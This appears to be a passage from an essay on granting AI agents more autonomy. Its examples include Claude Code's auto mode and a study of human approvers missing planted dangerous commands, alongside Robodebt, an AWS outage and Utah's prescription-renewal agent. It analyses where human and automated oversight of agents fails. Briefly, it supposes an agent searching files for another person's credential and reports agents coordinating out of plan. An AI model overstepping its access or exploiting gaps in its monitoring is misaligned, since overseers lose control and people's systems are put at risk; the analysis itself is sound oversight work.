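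A cheaper test is to mix 100 old claims with known errors into a copy of the workflow. If each clerk misses half the errors, 12 or 13 of these claims should get past three clerks, 25 past two, and 50 past one. The insurer would see this doubling before it dropped a clerk from the real workflow. The doubling depends on the clerks working independently. If all three skim the file and miss the same errors, dropping one adds little risk, because the extra clerk was providing little protection.

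Users of Claude Code have widened its authority in small steps of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had, by June 2026, written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything.

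From August 14, new sessions on individual and team plans started in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. A sudden change like this exposes everyone at once, but it also gives somebody a reason to test it first. Anthropic spent several months comparing auto mode with manual approval, which nobody does before adding one more rule to a list.

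Deployers also take authority back. Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems after its December incident, and in the surveys that Plumb reports, more companies said in August 2026 than in July that they expected to keep human approval.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI, but it was a workflow that lost a human step. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that welfare recipients declared with their tax records. When the two differed, an officer asked the person for payslips or the employer for payroll records, and entered the pay for each fortnight into a debt calculator. After the department automated this in 2016, people had to enter their own past pay online, and if they didn't, the software averaged the income in their tax records. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public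 administration*, point out that the method of calculation stayed the same but its inputs changed.

The change mattered because benefits depend on income in each fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earned $26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 of the 26 fortnights, and claimed benefits only in the other 13. Averaging assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight, so the software calculates a debt she doesn't owe.

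The scale also increased, from about 20,000 investigations a year by officers to about 20,000 letters a week from the new system. The department tested the system in a limited release of 1,000 cases in July 2016, but began full automation that September, according to the ombudsman's report *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Experience with the manual process was also a poor guide to the automated one, because officers had investigated only the 20,000 highest-risk cases out of roughly 300,000 mismatches a year.

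Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available". But according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging.

### What scripted use can't test

A script also limits a model to an unusual set of cases. Suppose the shop's model labels 3,000 emails without an error. Its error rate on such emails is then below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the shop replaces the workflow with an agent, some of the agent's work will be new, such as deciding how much to pay or whether to believe a story about a neighbour. If s is the share of new work and u is the highest error rate consistent with the old record, the overall error rate could be as high as

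```
(1 − s) × u + s
```

With s at 10%, this comes to 10.1%. A record ten times as long would lower it only to 10.01%, because more emails of the old kind provide no evidence about the new work.

This worst case assumes that the agent gets every new decision wrong. That is unlikely, since a model that reads customers' emails well will probably read a refund policy well too. But some failures can't happen inside a script. A model that only labels emails can't search files for somebody else's credential, so even a million correct labels would be no evidence that it wouldn't do so if it could.

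The scripted period does produce records that can be used for a better test. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal set of test cases. Of the five that did, four had built theirs from data they already had, such as logs and support tickets. The shop's most useful records are of the exceptions that its staff resolved, because the script never let the model handle those. The shop could switch off an agent's payment tool, give it a thousand of these exceptions, and compare its proposed decisions with what the staff did.

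### When approval becomes a habit

The claims example assumed that each clerk kept catching half the errors. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why that is optimistic. She was writing about factories and aircraft, where software runs a process and a person watches for faults. Even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.

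Operators who only watch also lose the skills they need to take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction when a company installs software because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems remained.

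Anthropic's research on auto mode found much the same with coding agents. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, but that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and in each session the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

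Anthropic's figures also suggest that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116.

Caution is warranted here because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the study to justify a change that lets its agents run for longer. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, not on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". That may explain the low overall score better than it explains the fall during a session, although paid testers may also get bored faster than people working on their own code.

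Other evidence suggests that people do pay attention when they have something worth judging. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners. The insurer might therefore get more protection from a clerk who examines 20 doubtful claims a day than from one who approves every claim.

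The worst effect of routine approval on later autonomy may be the record it leaves. A 99% approval rate could come from an excellent model or from a clerk who has stopped checking its answers, and a manager who sees only the rate may take it as a reason to remove the clerk from the process. The insurer could distinguish the two by having clerks decide a few claims each day before they see the model's answer. This would also keep the clerks in practice. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift for a similar reason.

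The exceptions in a scripted workflow give staff regular practice on difficult cases, which they lose when an agent handles nearly everything. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. She also worried that the first people to supervise such systems were relying on skills from years of manual work, and that their successors would lack those skills.

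### Workflows that set one another off

Once a company has scripted enough jobs, the workflows depend on one another. An outage at AWS on October 19 and 20, 2025, shows that connected systems can fail even when each part follows its rules. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that keeps an address list for DynamoDB, a database service that many other services use.

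One program writes new versions of the list. Three copies of a second program publish them independently, so that if one fails the others can carry on. Each copy checks only once, before it starts, that its version is newer than the published one. On October 19 one copy was unusually slow. While it worked, another copy published a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the new list with its old one, which the other copy deleted as out of date. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the automation couldn't repair the damage.

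Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours. A program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them while the database was unreachable. When it tried to reconnect to a huge number of servers, the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, delayed network settings caused working machines to fail their health checks, and another automatic system took them out of service.

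This case involved no language model, and one company ran all the parts, so it is only indirect evidence about AI workflows. Unscripted agents can also affect one another in unplanned ways, as OpenAI's did when they coordinated on a message board. But scripting adds connections through which a later agent's mistake can spread. If the insurer's claims workflow also books repairs and adjusts premiums, an agent that takes over the claims decision will affect repairs and premiums too.

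The outage also shows the value of being able to slow or stop a system. Engineers limited incoming work, restarted some machines and switched off the automatic removals, which brought healthy capacity back. AWS then disabled the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it, and planned regular tests of the recovery process that had failed. A company that maintains and tests its old script has a similar fallback if an agent misbehaves. Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. People did badly at approving commands in Anthropic's experiment, but they may do better when requests are rare and follow an obvious sign of trouble.

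### Autonomy in stages

Utah is testing a more deliberate way to widen an agent's authority. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an agent built by the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. It may not start new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances.

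According to Healthesystems, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the renewals reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Fortune (2026) describes a stricter first stage, with 250 renewals reviewed for each category of medication, followed by random checks of 10%.

In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Without the doctors' review, about one request in 15 would have led to a renewal the doctor didn't support. At launch, Doctronic had said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The two figures may measure different things, and the 91% comes from a small sample judged by Doctronic's own doctors. Still, anyone who had skipped this first stage of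 review because of the 99.2% figure would have taken a much bigger risk than they expected.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme. The state's AI office replied that doctors still review every recommendation in this phase, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That reply addresses the concern about current patients but not when the agent will be ready for the next stage.

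Reviewing a few hundred patients can reveal common disagreements but will probably miss rare disasters. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 would cause serious harm, and each patient has one renewal. The first 250 patients would include no such case 78% of the time. The next 1,000 would include at least one 63% of the time, but doctors review those renewals only after they have been sent to the pharmacy. If doctors check only 10% after that, the agent will make about ten harmful renewals for every one that appears in the sample.
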